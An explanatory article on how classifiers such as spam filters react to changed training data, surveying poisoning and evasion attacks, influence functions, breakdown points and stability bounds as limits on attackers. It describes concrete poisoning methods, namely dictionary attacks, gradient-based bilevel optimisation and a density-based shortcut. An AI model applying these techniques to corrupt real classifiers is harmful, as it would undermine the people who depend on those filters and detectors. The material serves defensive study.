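# Classifier Sensitivity to Training Data and Exploitability by Attackers

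## Classifiers, attackers and training data

A classifier is a rule that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. A spam filter labels emails "spam" or "legitimate", and an intrusion detector labels network traffic "attack" or "normal". Statisticians also call classifiers discrimination algorithms, where "discrimination" means telling classes apart. Most classifiers today are built by machine learning, in which a program works out the rule from examples, so anyone who can influence the examples can influence the rule. A classifier that changes a great deal when its training data change a little is easier for an attacker to exploit. Making it less sensitive usually reduces its accuracy somewhat, so its owner has to decide how much sensitivity to allow.

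The examples make up the training set. For a spam filter, each example is an email with a label, "spam" or "legitimate", usually assigned by a person. A training algorithm looks for the rule with the smallest total error on this set, and the filter then applies that rule to unlabeled emails. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, calls these the training stage and the deployment stage. Each email can be represented as a point in a space with one dimension for every property the filter considers, such as whether the word "invoice" occurs. The decision boundary is the surface that separates the points the filter treats as spam from those it lets through. Accuracy is the share of new emails that fall on the correct side. It does not distinguish between two errors with different consequences: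 false positives, legitimate emails that the filter blocks, and false negatives, spam that it lets through.

### A filter that learns from its users

SpamBayes, an open-source spam filter, learns such a rule from past email. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011) describes how it works. The filter gives each word a score that estimates the probability that an email containing the word is spam, based on how often the word has appeared in past spam and past legitimate email. To judge a new email, SpamBayes combines the scores of the email's words, treating them as independent evidence, and compares the result with two thresholds. It then labels the email as legitimate, spam or, if the result falls between the thresholds, "unsure". The filter periodically retrains on newer email, using the user's own sorting as the labels.

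A spam filter that is retrained on user reports can learn to catch new spam, but attackers can exploit the same learning process. Suppose spammers start to advertise a pill with an invented name. The first emails get through, users report them, and after retraining the filter gives the name a high spam score. A spammer can also send emails full of ordinary words, perhaps a whole dictionary of them. After users report these and the filter is retrained, it gives every word in the dictionary a higher spam score and starts sending legitimate mail, which uses the same words, to the spam folder. Huang and colleagues call this a dictionary attack. The attacker may hope that the user will switch the filter off. In a narrower version, the focused attack, the attacker tries to block one particular message, such as a customer's order to a competitor, by sending emails with words that it is likely to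 contain. In both attacks the users label the emails correctly, since they really are spam.

Attack emails change the scores of rare words more than those of common words. Suppose a word's score is the share of spam among the emails that contain it, without the smoothing that SpamBayes applies. A common word that has appeared in 1,000 legitimate emails and 10 spam emails scores about 1%, and ten attack emails raise it to about 2%. The same ten emails raise the score of a rare word that has appeared in two legitimate emails and no spam from 0% to 83%. Any one rare word is unlikely to appear in a given email, but the email is quite likely to contain several rare words, which is why Huang and colleagues found that poisoning many of them at once worked so well.

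The owner could slow all this down by never discarding old data. Huang and colleagues studied a different kind of detector, which draws a sphere around normal data and raises an alarm at anything outside it. They report that when all past data count towards the sphere's centre, the number of points an attacker must supply grows exponentially with the distance the attacker wants to move it. Keeping all the data also makes the detector slower to follow legitimate changes. A spam filter that did the same would resist a dictionary attack for longer, but it would also take longer to learn new spam words, such as the name of a pill.

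### Poisoning, evasion and three meanings of "sensitivity"

The dictionary attack is an example of poisoning, in which the attacker alters, adds or relabels training data and the resulting classifier causes the harm. In evasion, the attacker instead alters an input to a classifier that has already been trained. For example, a spammer might misspell a tell-tale word or pad an advertisement with words common in legitimate mail. *Adequacy of the Gradient-Descent Method for Classifier Evasion Attacks* (Han and Rubinstein, 2017) defines the evader's problem for a classifier that gives each input x a score f(x) and assigns the class by the score's sign. The attacker looks for the smallest change δ such that f(x + δ) and f(x) have opposite signs, where the size of δ is the sum of the absolute changes to all the input's features.

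Vassilev and colleagues date the first poisoning attacks to 2006, against a system that generated computer worm signatures, and to 2008, against spam filters. They also describe backdoor attacks, which require access to both the training data and the classifier's inputs. The attacker plants a pattern in the training data and later adds the same pattern to inputs the attacker wants misclassified.

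Researchers use "sensitivity" for at least three properties of a classifier. Training sensitivity is how much the learned classifier changes when its training data change slightly. It matters for poisoning and has several formal measures. Sensitivity to a single input is how small a change to one email or image can flip its predicted class, which matters for evasion. Distributional sensitivity is how fast a fixed classifier's accuracy changes when the statistics of the data it classifies shift, for instance because spam becomes more common or spammers change their style. *Adversarial training with restricted data manipulation* (2025) uses the word in this last sense, although its subject is evasion.

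Two deliberately crude spam filters show that sensitivity to training data and vulnerability to edited emails can occur separately. The first follows a hand-written rule and blocks every email that contains the word "lottery". It has no training data to poison, but an attacker can get an email past it by deleting that word. The second gives every email whichever label is more common in its training set, so editing an email has no effect. If the set contains 500 spam emails and 501 legitimate ones, the filter lets everything through, but adding two more emails labelled as spam makes it block everything. As long as it lets everything through, its accuracy equals the share of legitimate mail, so if spam grows from 10% to 60% of the traffic, accuracy falls from 90% to 40% even though the training set hasn't changed.

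A proof or experiment about one kind of sensitivity therefore does not automatically apply to another. The two kinds may be linked for a particular training method, but someone has to demonstrate the link.

Low attack success does not necessarily mean low sensitivity, even within evasion. Han and Rubinstein attacked support vector machines, which are classifiers trained to leave the widest possible gap between the classes. In the kind they studied, each training example influences the score of nearby points, and a setting called γ controls how quickly that influence fades with distance. Their attack used gradient descent, which changes the input in small steps, each in the direction that lowers the score fastest. On a toy dataset with two features, models with γ = 100 and γ = 10,000 both classified every test point correctly. The attack moved two chosen points to the first model's decision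 boundary. Against the second model, the same points moved away from the boundary or needed far more steps, because the score was almost flat over large regions and the attack had no direction to follow. On handwritten digits and on spam, a small decrease in γ likewise produced a sudden jump in the attack's success.

The result applies to one method of searching for δ, and a different method might still find a small one. Vassilev and colleagues describe a later attack that broke several defences relying on hiding such slopes. The training data stayed fixed during each attack, so the experiments do not show how the same classifiers would fare against poisoning.

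### What an attacker wants, knows and can afford

An attacker who wants spam to reach the inbox needs false negatives, which security researchers call a violation of integrity. An attacker who wants the user to abandon the filter needs enough errors of every kind to make it useless, which is a violation of availability. A third goal, extracting private information from the classifier, is outside this subject. Attackers also differ in how many emails they target. The sender of a focused attack cares about a single email and may gain nothing from ruining the filter for everyone else's mail.

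An attacker's knowledge of a classifier ranges from complete to almost none. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the training data, the type of model and its settings. In a black-box attack, the attacker can at most submit inputs and observe the outputs. Grey-box attacks lie in between. Huang and colleagues recommend Auguste Kerckhoffs's principle from cryptography, which holds that a system's security should not rest on unrealistic expectations of secrecy. They generally assume that the attacker knows the training algorithm. They also warn that a defender who plans for an all-knowing attacker may be too pessimistic, and they note that training data is often easier to keep secret than the method.

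An attacker's budget can be measured as a number of examples or as a total amount of alteration. The first measure suits a spammer, who can write any email at all but can get only so many into the training set. The second suits an attacker on a backbone network, who can shift many data points but each only slightly, because other people's traffic fills every measurement. Huang and colleagues describe an attack on a detector of traffic floods on such a network, in which the attacker could see only the traffic at one entry point. Adding enough traffic during training to raise the average load on the links by 10% increased the share of later floods that the detector missed from 3.67% to 28%.

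Exploitability here means the most harm that an attacker with a given budget can do to a classifier. It is undefined until someone specifies the attacker's budget, goal and knowledge. An experiment with only one attack, such as the one that produced the 28% figure, gives a lower limit on exploitability, because a better attack with the same budget might do more harm.

Real attacks may fall well short of the worst case. Vassilev and colleagues cite a study of a commercial phishing-page detector, in which researchers identified 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that the image classifier had marked as uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images rather than using optimisation. A worst-case figure can therefore be a poor forecast of what simple, everyday attacks will do.

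### The vocabulary of games

The best defence and the best attack each depend on what the other side does, so many researchers model the contest as a game. A game has players, a set of strategies for each player, and payoffs, which are each player's gains or losses under every combination of strategies.

Suppose an owner has two warehouses and one night guard. The north building holds goods worth $3,000 and the south building holds goods worth $1,000. A thief will break into one of them tonight. If the guard is in that building, the thief leaves with nothing. Otherwise the thief takes everything in the building, and the owner loses what the thief gains. Each player has two strategies, north and south.

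No fixed pair of choices is stable. If the guard is in the north, the thief prefers the south, but then the owner would rather have the guard in the south, which sends the thief back north. The outcome is stable only if both players use mixed strategies, choosing at random with fixed probabilities. Suppose the guard is in the north with probability p. The thief can expect 3,000 × (1 − p) dollars from the north and 1,000 × p dollars from the south, and the two are equal when p = 3/4. The same calculation for the owner's losses shows that the thief goes north with probability 1/4. The owner's expected loss is then $750, compared with $1,000 if the guard always stood in the north and the thief knew it. Neither player can do better by changing strategy alone, so this pair of strategies is a Nash equilibrium.

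In *Large-Scale Strategic Games and Adversarial Machine Learning*, Alpcan, Rubinstein and Leckie (2016) model the general case by giving each player a cost function that depends on all players' decisions. A player's best response is the decision that minimises this cost when the others' decisions are fixed. At a Nash equilibrium, every player's decision is a best response to the others' decisions.

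In a Stackelberg game, one player commits first, and the other responds after seeing the commitment. The owner might announce that the guard will be in the north with probability 3/4, without revealing where the guard will be tonight. In the game above, this announcement doesn't increase the owner's expected loss. The order of moves starts to matter when one side's gain differs from the other's loss. Suppose the thief can sell the southern goods for $2,000, but replacing them costs the owner only $1,000. If both players choose at the same time, the owner's expected loss at equilibrium is still $750. If the owner publicly commits to a probability just above 60% for the north, the thief does better in the south, and the owner's expected loss falls to about $600.

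Contests of this sort between a defender and an attacker are security games, which have been applied to airport security. *Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings under Uncertainty* (2021) points out that a defender who runs a classifier is limited by the cost of false alarms rather than by a fixed number of guards. The order of moves carries over more directly. In the game that Huang and colleagues describe, the defender chooses a learning algorithm, and the attacker, who may know that choice, decides how to corrupt the training data and the later inputs. The classifier is then trained, and both players' success depends on its predictions. When the attacker knows the algorithm, this is a Stackelberg game in which the defender moves first.

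### The Melbourne project

Benjamin Rubinstein led a project on the security of learning systems at the University of Melbourne. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from new technology, funded it in 2015. The institute's grant page, *Security Evaluation of Machine Learning Systems* (2023), lists a grant of $98,532 to develop usable software for finding vulnerabilities. The project planned to express the attacker's task, either evasion or poisoning, as an optimisation problem. A program would then solve it by gradient descent, taking small downhill steps and returning to the permitted range of changes after each one. Automatic differentiation, which computes slopes from a program's own code, would let one tool work on many different classifiers without new mathematics for each.

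According to the Future of Life Institute's *Cybersecurity and Machine Learning*, Rubinstein built a software tool out of concern that existing methods are too theoretical for security staff, who have no time to redo the analysis for every new system. The article compares the tool to someone who walks around a castle looking for holes in the walls. Rubinstein adds that a defender has to protect every point because an attacker needs to succeed at only one. The group also built a demonstration that altered a photograph of one person's face until a recognition system misidentified it as another person's.

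Neither that article nor *AI Researcher Benjamin Rubinstein*, the institute's profile by Kumar (2016), states a tradeoff between sensitivity and exploitability or describes a risk-management game. The closest remark is in the project summary, which Kumar reproduces, that the adaptability that makes learning systems so beneficial "can also be exploited by sophisticated adversaries". More specific claims have to come from the research itself. The publications listed under the project include Han and Rubinstein's evasion experiments and a 2016 paper in which Alpcan and colleagues acknowledge the institute's grant and present a game where the attacker distorts training data.

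## How to measure a classifier's reaction to changed training data

One false training point can move a classifier's boundary a long way or hardly at all, depending on how the training algorithm uses its data. Suppose a classifier separates two classes by a single measurement. The measurement follows a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) with standard deviation 1 in both classes, and its mean is 0 in the first class and 4 in the second. The training set has 99 examples of each class. The training algorithm averages each class and puts the boundary halfway between the two averages. The classifier then assigns every input below the boundary to the first class. If the averages are exactly 0 and 4, the boundary is at 2 and the classifier misclassifies about 2.3% of new inputs.

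An attacker now adds one false example with the value 100 to the first class. That class's average rises from 0 to 1, and the boundary moves to 2.5. Errors in the first class fall to 0.6%, but 6.7% of the second class now lies below the boundary, so the average error rises to about 3.7%. A false example with the value 1,000 would move the boundary to 7, and the classifier would assign almost everything to the first class.

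The owner could use medians instead of averages. The median of 99 values is the 50th in order of size, and adding one larger value moves it halfway to the 51st. Neighbouring values near the centre of the class are about 0.025 apart, so the boundary moves by about 0.006, whether the false point is at 100 or at a million. On clean Gaussian data, however, the median's variance as an estimate of the centre is about 1.57 times that of the average. The boundary's standard deviation rises from 0.071 to 0.089, which adds less than 0.02 percentage points to the expected error. With averages, the single false point added 1.4 percentage points. Using medians looks worthwhile here, although the small increase in expected error is always present and the owner benefits only when someone attacks.

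Nelson showed in *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments* (2010) that the sphere-shaped detector Huang and colleagues studied has the same weakness when its centre is an average.

### Influence functions

Statisticians distinguish between how much a tiny disturbance changes an estimate, which the influence function measures, and how large a disturbance it takes to ruin the estimate. *Robust Statistics for GNSS Positioning under Harsh Conditions*, a paper on satellite navigation, recounts how Peter Huber, a founder of robust statistics, compared these to asking how a slight load alters a bridge and how heavy a load would bring it down.

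Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, applied this technique to modern machine learning. They consider a model whose parameters θ minimise the average loss over n training points, where the loss L measures how badly the model does on one example. They then give one training point z a little extra weight and calculate how fast the loss on a test point changes:

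influence of z on the test loss = −∇L(z_test)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

The gradient ∇L measures how quickly the loss on an example changes with each parameter. The Hessian H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, and it describes how sharply that loss curves around its minimum.

The formula follows from the slope of the average training loss, which is zero at the minimum. Extra weight ε on z adds a slope of ε∇L(z), and the parameters shift until the slope of the average loss cancels it. A shift of Δ changes that slope by about HΔ, so Δ is about −εH⁻¹∇L(z). Multiplying Δ by the test gradient gives the estimated change in test loss. Removing z corresponds to ε = −1/n, so the formula can estimate the effect of removal without retraining.

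The training gradient is large for points that the model fits badly, so outliers and mislabelled examples have more influence. The inverse Hessian is large in directions where the parameters can move without much increase in the loss on the other training points. The test gradient shows which parameters matter for the prediction in question.

For the average in the example above, the loss ½(x − θ)² has gradient θ − x and Hessian 1. The influence of a point on the average is therefore its distance from the average, which can grow without limit. With a weight of 1/99, the false point at 100 should raise the average by 1.01, close to the true rise of 1. The approximation is much worse for a large group. For 99 false points at 100, it predicts a rise of 100, but the true rise is 50. *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions* (Basu, You and Feizi, 2019) adds second-order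 terms, which brought the estimates closer to the true effects of removing groups from linear models.

A first-order estimate can miss the harm done by even one false point. When the boundary is at 2, a tiny move to the right corrects as many first-class errors as it creates second-class errors. The estimated effect on the average error is therefore zero, but the false point actually raises it by 1.4 percentage points. Including the curvature of the error gives an estimate of 1.35 points.

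Koh and Liang checked the formula by removing training points one at a time and retraining. For logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, on 55,000 images of handwritten digits, the predicted and actual changes in loss matched closely. The formula assumes that training has reached the minimum of a smooth, bowl-shaped loss. For a small neural network that met neither condition, the correlation between predicted and actual changes was still 0.86. For a linear support vector machine (SVM), the estimates were at first considerably too large because the loss has a kink, called the hinge, where the second derivative does not exist. Calculating influence with a smoothed version of the hinge raised the correlation to 0.95.

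Influence can be concentrated in very few training points. Koh and Liang took data on about 20,000 diabetic patients, removed 20 of the 24 young children, and trained a model to predict who would return to hospital. Three of the four remaining children had returned. The model misjudged many children in the test set. For one of them, each of the four training children had 30 to 40 times as much influence on the prediction as the next most influential patient. The model's coefficients did not reveal this, since 14 of the 127 features had a larger coefficient than the one that marked a patient as a child.

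Defenders can use these estimates to decide which training data to inspect, and attackers can use them to choose which training points to alter. Koh and Liang flipped 10% of the labels in a spam dataset and found that repairing the data took fewer checks when they started with the most influential emails than when they started with those with the highest loss.

### Breakdown points

The breakdown point is the smallest share of the data that someone must replace to push an estimate arbitrarily far. Davies and Gather (2007), in *The Breakdown Point*, trace the idea to Frank Hampel's 1968 work and the finite-sample version to David Donoho and Huber in the early 1980s. For 99 values, the average has a breakdown point of 1/99, because replacing a single value can move it anywhere. The median has a breakdown point of 50/99, about one half, which is the highest possible for any estimate of the centre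 that shifts by the same amount as the data when every value shifts equally.

An attack below the breakdown point can still do serious harm, even when the breakdown point is high. If an attacker replaces 40 randomly chosen values of the first class with very large ones, that class's median does not break down, but it rises to about 1 and the boundary moves to about 2.5. One false point moved the boundary between the averages just as far.

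The breakdown point can also depend on the sample. Davies and Gather give the example of the median absolute deviation, a measure of spread equal to the median distance from the median. Its breakdown point is 5/11 for eleven distinct values. But in their sample of eleven values, five equal 1.3. Replacing one other value with 1.3 makes a majority identical, so the estimated spread falls to zero, which statisticians also count as breakdown. That sample's breakdown point is therefore 1/11.

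Classifiers need a different definition of breakdown, because their coefficients can stay finite while their predictions become little better than guessing. A linear classifier multiplies each feature by a coefficient, adds the results and a constant, and assigns the class by the sign of the total. Doubling the constant and every coefficient leaves every label unchanged, so the size of the coefficients reveals little about accuracy. In *Assessing Robustness of Classification Using an Angular Breakdown Point*, Zhao, Yu and Liu (2018) generated two classes of 100 points, centred at (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and replaced one point of the first class with an outlier near (−240, 0). Three common classifiers then had error rates of about 45%, compared with about 16% for the best possible boundary. Their coefficients were still finite, so this failure did not count as breakdown under the ordinary definition.

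Outliers in the training data can change the direction of a classifier's boundary. Many training algorithms use a loss that grows without limit as a point moves further onto the wrong side of the boundary, so one distant outlier can outweigh all the other points. Zhao and colleagues therefore define the angular breakdown point as the smallest share of outliers that can turn the coefficient vector by at least 90 degrees. At that angle the classifier may do no better than guessing.

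### Disagreement between clean and poisoned classifiers

A measure for security should also detect damage much less severe than collapse. Nelson, Biggio and Laskov included the attacker's corruption in the learning problem and derived a robustness criterion from it in *Understanding the risk factors of learning in adversarial environments* (2011). The criterion is based on how often a classifier trained on clean data and one trained on corrupted data give different labels to the same input.

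In the example with averages, the two classifiers disagree on the inputs between 2 and 2.5, which make up about 3.0% of the total. The clean classifier labels about 2.2% of the total correctly in this range and the other 0.8% incorrectly, so the error rises by 1.4 percentage points. The disagreement rate is always at least as large as the change in error. Measuring disagreement doesn't require the true labels of the test inputs, and the rate is zero if the coefficients change but no predicted label does.

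The measured reaction depends on how the training data is corrupted, so testing one poisoned training set gives only a lower limit on the worst case, as it does for exploitability. A guarantee requires the maximum over everything the attacker could do, which is usually hard to compute.

### Uniform stability

*Stability and Generalization* (Bousquet and Elisseeff, 2002) provides a guarantee that avoids this search. It shows that a model's error on its training data is a good guide to its error on new data if no single training point has much effect on the model. The paper does not address attackers.

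An algorithm has uniform stability b if removing any one point from any training set of size m changes the loss on any example by at most b. The bound must hold even for unlikely training sets, points and examples. Bousquet and Elisseeff call an algorithm stable if b shrinks in proportion to 1/m.

The loss has to allow values between 0 and 1. If it is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, b can only be 0 or 1, and it is 0 only for an algorithm that ignores its training data. The filter that gives every email the more common label in its training set has b = 1, because when the two labels are nearly tied, one email can change every prediction. Bousquet and Elisseeff therefore work with classifiers that compute a score and take its sign as the label. They use a clipped loss, which is 1 if the sign is wrong and 0 if the sign is right and the score is at least 1 in size. If the sign is right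 but the score is smaller than that, the loss falls in a straight line from 1 to 0 as the size of the score grows. The average clipped loss is never smaller than the error rate, so an upper limit on that average is also an upper limit on the error rate.

They also define a weaker property, hypothesis stability, which limits the average change in loss rather than the largest. For example, the nearest-neighbour classifier gives each input the label of the most similar training example. With 10,000 training examples, removing a given one changes at most one prediction in 10,000 on average. But the classifier's uniform stability is as bad as possible, because the removed example was the nearest one for some input. An attacker who adds a few points may therefore do little damage to the classifier as a whole, but can still block one particular email by adding a copy of it labelled as spam.

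### From stability to a limit on the attacker

Uniform stability limits exploitability. Replacing a training point means removing one point and adding another. The removal changes any loss by at most b, and so does the addition, because removing the new point would restore the same smaller set. One replacement therefore changes any loss by at most 2b, and k replacements change it by at most 2kb. This holds whatever the new points contain, even if the attacker knows which input the classifier will face. If the attacker can only add points, k additions change any loss by at most kb, provided b does not increase as the training set grows.

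In the master's thesis *Provable stability defenses for targeted data poisoning*, Vijitbenjaronk (2020) proposes stability as a sufficient condition for resisting poisoning and derives upper limits on what attacks can achieve. Experiments on handwritten digits and a 2007 spam collection supported the theory.

To get a number out of 2kb, someone has to know b. Bousquet and Elisseeff calculated it for kernel classifiers, which score an input by its similarity to the training examples. Training minimises the average loss plus a penalty, λ times the squared size of the scoring function. This penalty is a form of regularisation, and a larger λ favours simpler solutions. They proved that

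b ≤ σ²κ² / (2λm),

where σ is the fastest rate at which the loss can change with the score, and κ² is the largest similarity of any input to itself. One training point out of m pulls on the solution with a force of at most σκ/m. The penalty resists with a stiffness of 2λ, so the solution moves by at most σκ/(2λm). Multiplying by κ gives the largest change in a score, and multiplying by σ gives the largest change in a loss.

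The usual SVM loss has σ = 1, so the limit for k replaced points is kκ²/(λm), or the replaced share of the data times κ²/λ. With 10,000 training points and κ = 1, the value for the common Gaussian kernel, the limits are as follows.

| λ | Largest change in loss from one replaced point | Largest change from 100 replaced points (1%) | Replaced points at which the limit reaches 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
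| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 10,000 |
| 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.1 | 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 | 100 |
| 0.001 | 0.1 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.0001 | 1 | 100 | 1 |

If a classifier with λ = 0.1 has an average clipped loss of 5% on clean data, an attacker who replaces 1% of the training set cannot push its error above 15%. With λ = 0.01, the limit for the same attack is 1, which the clipped loss can never exceed anyway, so the guarantee is vacuous. Koh and Liang used λ = 0.005 for their digit-reading SVM. At that value, with κ = 1, replacing 0.5% of the data is enough to make the guarantee vacuous.

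Very strong regularisation makes the guarantee useless in another way. With κ = 1, no score can exceed 1/√λ in size, so at λ = 100 every score lies between −0.1 and 0.1, and every clipped loss is at least 0.9. The attacker can hardly change the loss, but it was already close to its maximum. The classifier may still get most labels right, but this guarantee cannot show it.

In experiments too, regularisation reduces the classifier's reaction. *Regularisation Can Mitigate Poisoning Attacks* (2020) maps how much damage one poisoned point does at each position. With a penalty on squared coefficients, the error rose very little wherever the point lay. The paper also cites earlier experiments in which the same share of poisoned data did less harm in a larger training set. The 2kb limit does not reflect this, because at a fixed λ it depends only on the share of data replaced.

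The limit also applies only if the owner fixes λ in advance. Owners often choose λ by trying several values, and poisoned data can affect that choice. *Hyperparameter Learning under Data Poisoning* (2023) criticises earlier tests of robustness for holding λ constant however much of the data the attacker controlled. When λ was tuned as part of training in its experiments, the tuning led to stronger regularisation as the attack became more damaging. A guarantee for the whole procedure would need a value of b that accounts for the choice of λ. Bousquet and Elisseeff's proof also leaves out the constant offset that standard SVMs add to the score.

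### When the attacker chooses the target

The sender of a focused attack, who wants the filter to block one particular message, needs only a single wrong label. Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues (2022), in *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning*, study an attacker who sees both the training set and the target input and may then replace up to a share η of the training examples. They define prediction stability through the share of inputs whose label such an attacker could change. An algorithm is prediction stable at level σ if, for a random training set and a random input, the probability that some permitted replacement changes the label is at most σ. (This σ has nothing to do with the rate in the kernel formula.)

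The definition doesn't consider whether the classifier's label before the attack was right. Hanneke and colleagues show how to combine it with accuracy. If a classifier errs on 3% of inputs without an attack, and the attacker can flip the label of 5%, then its error under targeted attack is between 5% and 8%. It is at least 5% because, with two classes, one of the two labels the attacker can choose between must be wrong. It is at most 8% because any input misclassified under attack either was already misclassified or has a label the attacker can flip. Low error under targeted poisoning therefore requires accuracy as well as prediction stability, since a classifier that always gives the same label is perfectly stable but useless.

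Choosing the false data separately for each target makes the attacker much stronger. In the example with averages, a single poisoned training set can push the boundary far to the right and change the label of every input above 2, which is half of all inputs. An attacker who sees the input before placing one false point can flip the label of any input. With medians, replacing one point moves the boundary by at most about 0.013 in either direction, so only about 0.14% of inputs are at risk.

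Hanneke and colleagues describe prediction stability as stricter than the earlier notion of algorithmic stability because the attacker can change more than one example and can choose which ones after seeing the target. They compare it with a version of algorithmic stability that averages over typical samples and random replacements. Uniform stability already covers the worst choice of example and target, and the 2kb step extends it to several examples. But uniform stability limits changes in loss, whereas prediction stability counts changed labels, and only on data the classifier is likely to receive.

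A classifier can also give each prediction a certificate, which is how many training examples an attacker could replace without changing the label. In the example, an input at 3 has a certificate of zero if the boundary comes from averages. With medians, an attacker who replaces first-class points with very large values has to replace nearly half the class to change the input's label. Computing the best possible certificate can require checking infinitely many altered training sets, so practical methods compute a smaller number that can be proved.

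No algorithm that learns anything can be perfectly stable on all data. Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues (2025), in *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning*, use a coin to explain why. A learner sees a series of tosses, some of which an attacker has altered, and must predict another toss. An accurate learner predicts heads for a coin that clearly favours heads and tails for one that clearly favours tails. Its prediction must switch somewhere in between, and for a coin near that point, a few altered tosses can change the prediction. A learner that chooses at random, with probabilities that shift gradually as the evidence changes, reacts less abruptly.

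Chornomaz and colleagues connect this kind of learner with differential privacy, a standard for protecting personal data that requires an algorithm's output probabilities to stay nearly the same when one person's record changes. The protection extends to several changed records but weakens as more records change, much as the 2kb limit does.

### A loose bound does not prove that an attack exists

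A small value of 2kb rules out a successful attack, but a large value does not show that one is possible, as the two versions of the midpoint classifier illustrate. For uniform stability, the score in the table is the distance from the boundary.

| | Boundary from averages | Boundary from medians |
|---|---|---|
| Shift caused by one added point at 100 | 0.5 | 0.006 |
| Disagreement with the clean classifier after that shift | 3.0% | 0.03% |
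| Breakdown point of each class's centre | 1/99 | 50/99 |
| Inputs that a targeted attacker can flip by replacing one point | all | 0.14% |
| Uniform stability b, with clipped loss | 1 | 1 |

Medians score as badly as averages on uniform stability, because the definition includes training sets that the owner will never see. Suppose 50 values of the first class were 0 and the other 49 were 1,000. The median would be 0, but removing one of the zeros would raise it to 500 and move the boundary from 2 to 252. If the 99 values came from a bell curve instead, one point could barely move the boundary.

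The attacker may also be unable to supply the points that affect the classifier most. If the measurement comes from a sensor with a maximum reading of 8, one false point moves the boundary between the averages by only 0.04, and the error rises by about 0.01 percentage points. The maps in *Hyperparameter Learning under Data Poisoning* show that a poisoned point's position matters in trained classifiers too. Without regularisation, the point raised the error sharply only in certain regions of the input space.

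Limits on what the attacker controls also matter in distributed learning, where many machines train one model together. *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* (2025) compares machines that hold poisoned data with machines that can send arbitrary messages. The paper proves a tighter stability bound for poisoned data, because the normal gradient calculation restricts their effect. It also proves that this bound cannot be much improved in general, by constructing a loss function and a pair of training sets for which the model reacts about as strongly as the bound allows. This example shows the worst case, and an owner's data may be far from it.

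A large reaction may also leave the labels unchanged. If the means of the two classes were 0 and 40 instead of 0 and 4, the false point at 100 would still move the boundary by half a unit, from 20 to 20.5. Almost no inputs lie between those values, so the error would not change.

Some stability bounds do not depend on the content of the data, so harmful and harmless changes to it give the same value. *Data-Dependent Stability Analysis of Adversarial Training* (2024) proves that, for models that learn in small steps, a standard uniform bound stays the same when an attacker poisons the data. The bound depends on quantities such as the number and size of the steps, the size of the training set and the steepness of the loss. It applies to two poisoned training sets that differ in one example, so it limits how much that example matters but does not measure how far poisoning has moved the model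 from the one that clean data would have produced.

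## How attackers exploit the reaction, and which classifiers suffer most

An attacker who can add false examples to a training set has far too many candidates to try them all, but can use the classifier's reaction to narrow the choice. If a small change to one false example moves the decision boundary in a way that raises the error, a larger change in the same direction will probably raise it further.

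### Poisoning as a two-level problem

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2019), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, write poisoning as one optimisation problem inside another. The attacker picks a false example x and gives it a label y. The learner trains on the clean data plus this example and arrives at parameters w. The attacker then measures the loss of the resulting classifier on clean validation examples, which play no part in the training:

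choose x to maximise L_val(w), where w minimises L_train on the clean data and (x, y)

Unlike in evasion, the classifier changes every time the attacker moves x, which makes the problem harder.

The false example affects the validation loss only through w. The slope the attacker needs is therefore the rate at which w changes with x, multiplied by the rate at which the validation loss changes with w. The first rate is a form of training sensitivity, and the attacker can calculate it without retraining for every possible x. As in the influence function, the calculation divides the change in the slope of the training loss by the curvature of that loss. If the loss has little curvature, the parameters move a long way, and the attacker gains more from the same change in x.

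Demontis and colleagues used a program that moves the false example x one step in the direction that raises the validation loss fastest. The program then brings x back into the permitted range if necessary, retrains the classifier and repeats. It typically stops after about a hundred steps, when another step would raise the loss almost no further. An attacker with many false examples can optimise them one at a time.

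Suppose the classifier that puts its boundary halfway between two class averages has 99 examples of each class, with averages of 0 and 4. The attacker starts the search by adding a false example at 4, labeled as the class that averages 0. The boundary moves from 2 to 2.02, and each unit added to the example's value moves it by another 0.005. The error barely changes at first, but it rises with the example's value, so the attacker keeps increasing that value. Once the example has reached 100, another ten units add about 0.3 percentage points to the error. The search ends only at the largest value the attacker can supply.

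If the classifier uses medians, moving the false example from 100 to 110 changes nothing. A larger value would do no more harm, so the slope is zero and the attacker's search stops. But a zero slope doesn't always mean the classifier is safe. Han and Rubinstein's evasion attacks stalled in flat regions that another search might have crossed.

An attacker who does not know the victim's classifier can train a substitute on similar data and optimise the false examples against the substitute. Demontis and colleagues found that this poisoning usually worked best when the substitute's regularisation was about as strong as the victim's. The resulting examples sometimes did more harm than those optimised directly against the victim, probably because a search on a smoother function is less likely to get stuck at a poor solution. Even a search with full knowledge of the victim therefore gives only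 a lower limit on how exploitable the victim is.

### A shortcut against linear classifiers

The two-level search takes a lot of computation because the learner has to retrain many times, and the work needed to calculate the parameter shift exactly grows with the cube of the number of parameters. In 2021, Cinà, Vascon and colleagues asked in *The Hammer and the Nut* whether an attack on a linear classifier needs this search.

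One attack looks for the place where the examples of one class are most densely packed and adds false examples there with the other class's label. The attacker needs a sample of similar data but not the victim's training set, and saves time by never retraining the classifier. The program saves more time by building each false image as a weighted mixture of real ones and adjusting only the weights. Fifteen weights were enough for digit images with 784 pixels.

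The attack works because a linear classifier has a single flat boundary. It can fit mislabelled examples in the middle of a class only by moving the whole boundary, which changes how it labels many other inputs. A more flexible classifier can bend its boundary around those examples.

Cinà and colleagues tested linear SVMs and logistic regression on pairs of handwritten digits and on small photographs of frogs, horses and ships. When false examples made up 20% of the training data, the shortcut did about as much damage as the two-level attacks, and sometimes more. Against an SVM that distinguishes 4 from 0, the shortcut took 11 seconds and the two-level attack took 123. Against logistic regression on frogs and ships, the shortcut took 9 seconds and the two-level attack took more than four and a half hours. Pixel values have fixed limits, so the two-level attacks could not use extreme values,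 which may have helped the shortcut. If values were unlimited, a false example in the middle of the other class would do far less harm to the midpoint classifier than a distant one.

### Overall accuracy, one input or a hidden trigger

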